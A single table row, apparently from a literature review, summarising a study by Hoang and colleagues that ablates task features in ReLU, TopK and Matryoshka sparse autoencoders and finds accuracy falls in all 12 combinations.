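| ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka (Hoang and colleagues) | Removing each SAE's own task features | Accuracy falls in all 12 combinations | Causally relevant features in each type; no test of shared features or interchangeable effects |
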